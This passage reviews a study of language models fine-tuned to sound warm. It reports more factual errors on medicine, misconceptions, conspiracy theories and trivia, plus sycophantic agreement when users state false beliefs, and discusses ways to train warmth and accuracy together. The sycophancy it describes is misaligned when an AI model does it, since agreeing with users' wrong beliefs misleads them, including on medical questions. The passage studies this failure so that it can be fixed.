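Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained models directly for warmth, without using ratings. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies, from conversations that users had shared, to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten replies. People who compared replies confirmed that the trained models' replies seemed warmer.

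The researchers asked the original and warm models questions with known answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

| Questions | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The increase reached 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, but was only 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. (The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than most of these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions.)

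When users stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Warmth training raised the error rate by roughly 7 points even when users stated no wrong belief, so about 4 points come from a greater tendency to go along with the user.

Several checks point to warmth as the cause of the increase in errors. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most of the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable. The researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten to be cold and concise. These did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.

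The warm rewrites may have lost some facts. The researchers compared 50 of them with the originals, but if 2% of the rewrites had lost something important, a sample of 50 would contain no such case 36% of the time. However, the cold rewrites could also have lost facts, and they did no comparable harm.

The training also changed more than compassion. The rewriting instructions, published in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), asked for empathy and reassurance, but also for validation of the user's feelings, an informal style and the manner of a trusted friend. The study can't show which of these caused the errors, and a model trained only to express sympathy might have stayed accurate.

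### Training for warmth and accuracy together

A reply can be both warm and honest. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study read replies that criticised them warmly, and Isley and colleagues' receptive rewrites almost always kept the original verdict. Training a model to write such replies reliably is difficult, and Ibrahim and colleagues call it an open question.

Ibrahim and colleagues' own training data may be part of the problem. Most of it came from ordinary requests for facts, advice, code or creative writing, and probably few of the replies had to correct a user. The models were therefore trained on thousands of warm replies, but perhaps hardly any that disagreed warmly. The researchers suggest adding such examples, perhaps from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together.

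The experiment with AI judges slightly suggests that the definition of warmth matters. When the judge emphasised each of 20 values, only mentorship didn't raise wrong agreement above the neutral model's level. A good mentor corrects people, so the instructions for mentorship may have rewarded correction where those for supportiveness penalised it. One exception out of 20 could easily be chance, but supportiveness would be simple to retest with instructions that reward kindly telling users that they are wrong.

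It may also help to have the model decide on its answer before working on the wording, as it did in Isley and colleagues' experiment, where Claude Sonnet 5 settled on a verdict before making it more receptive. That experiment used an instruction rather than training, and it concerned personal disputes, not facts. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing models to be warm reduced accuracy less than training them to be warm, though one model's performance still fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.
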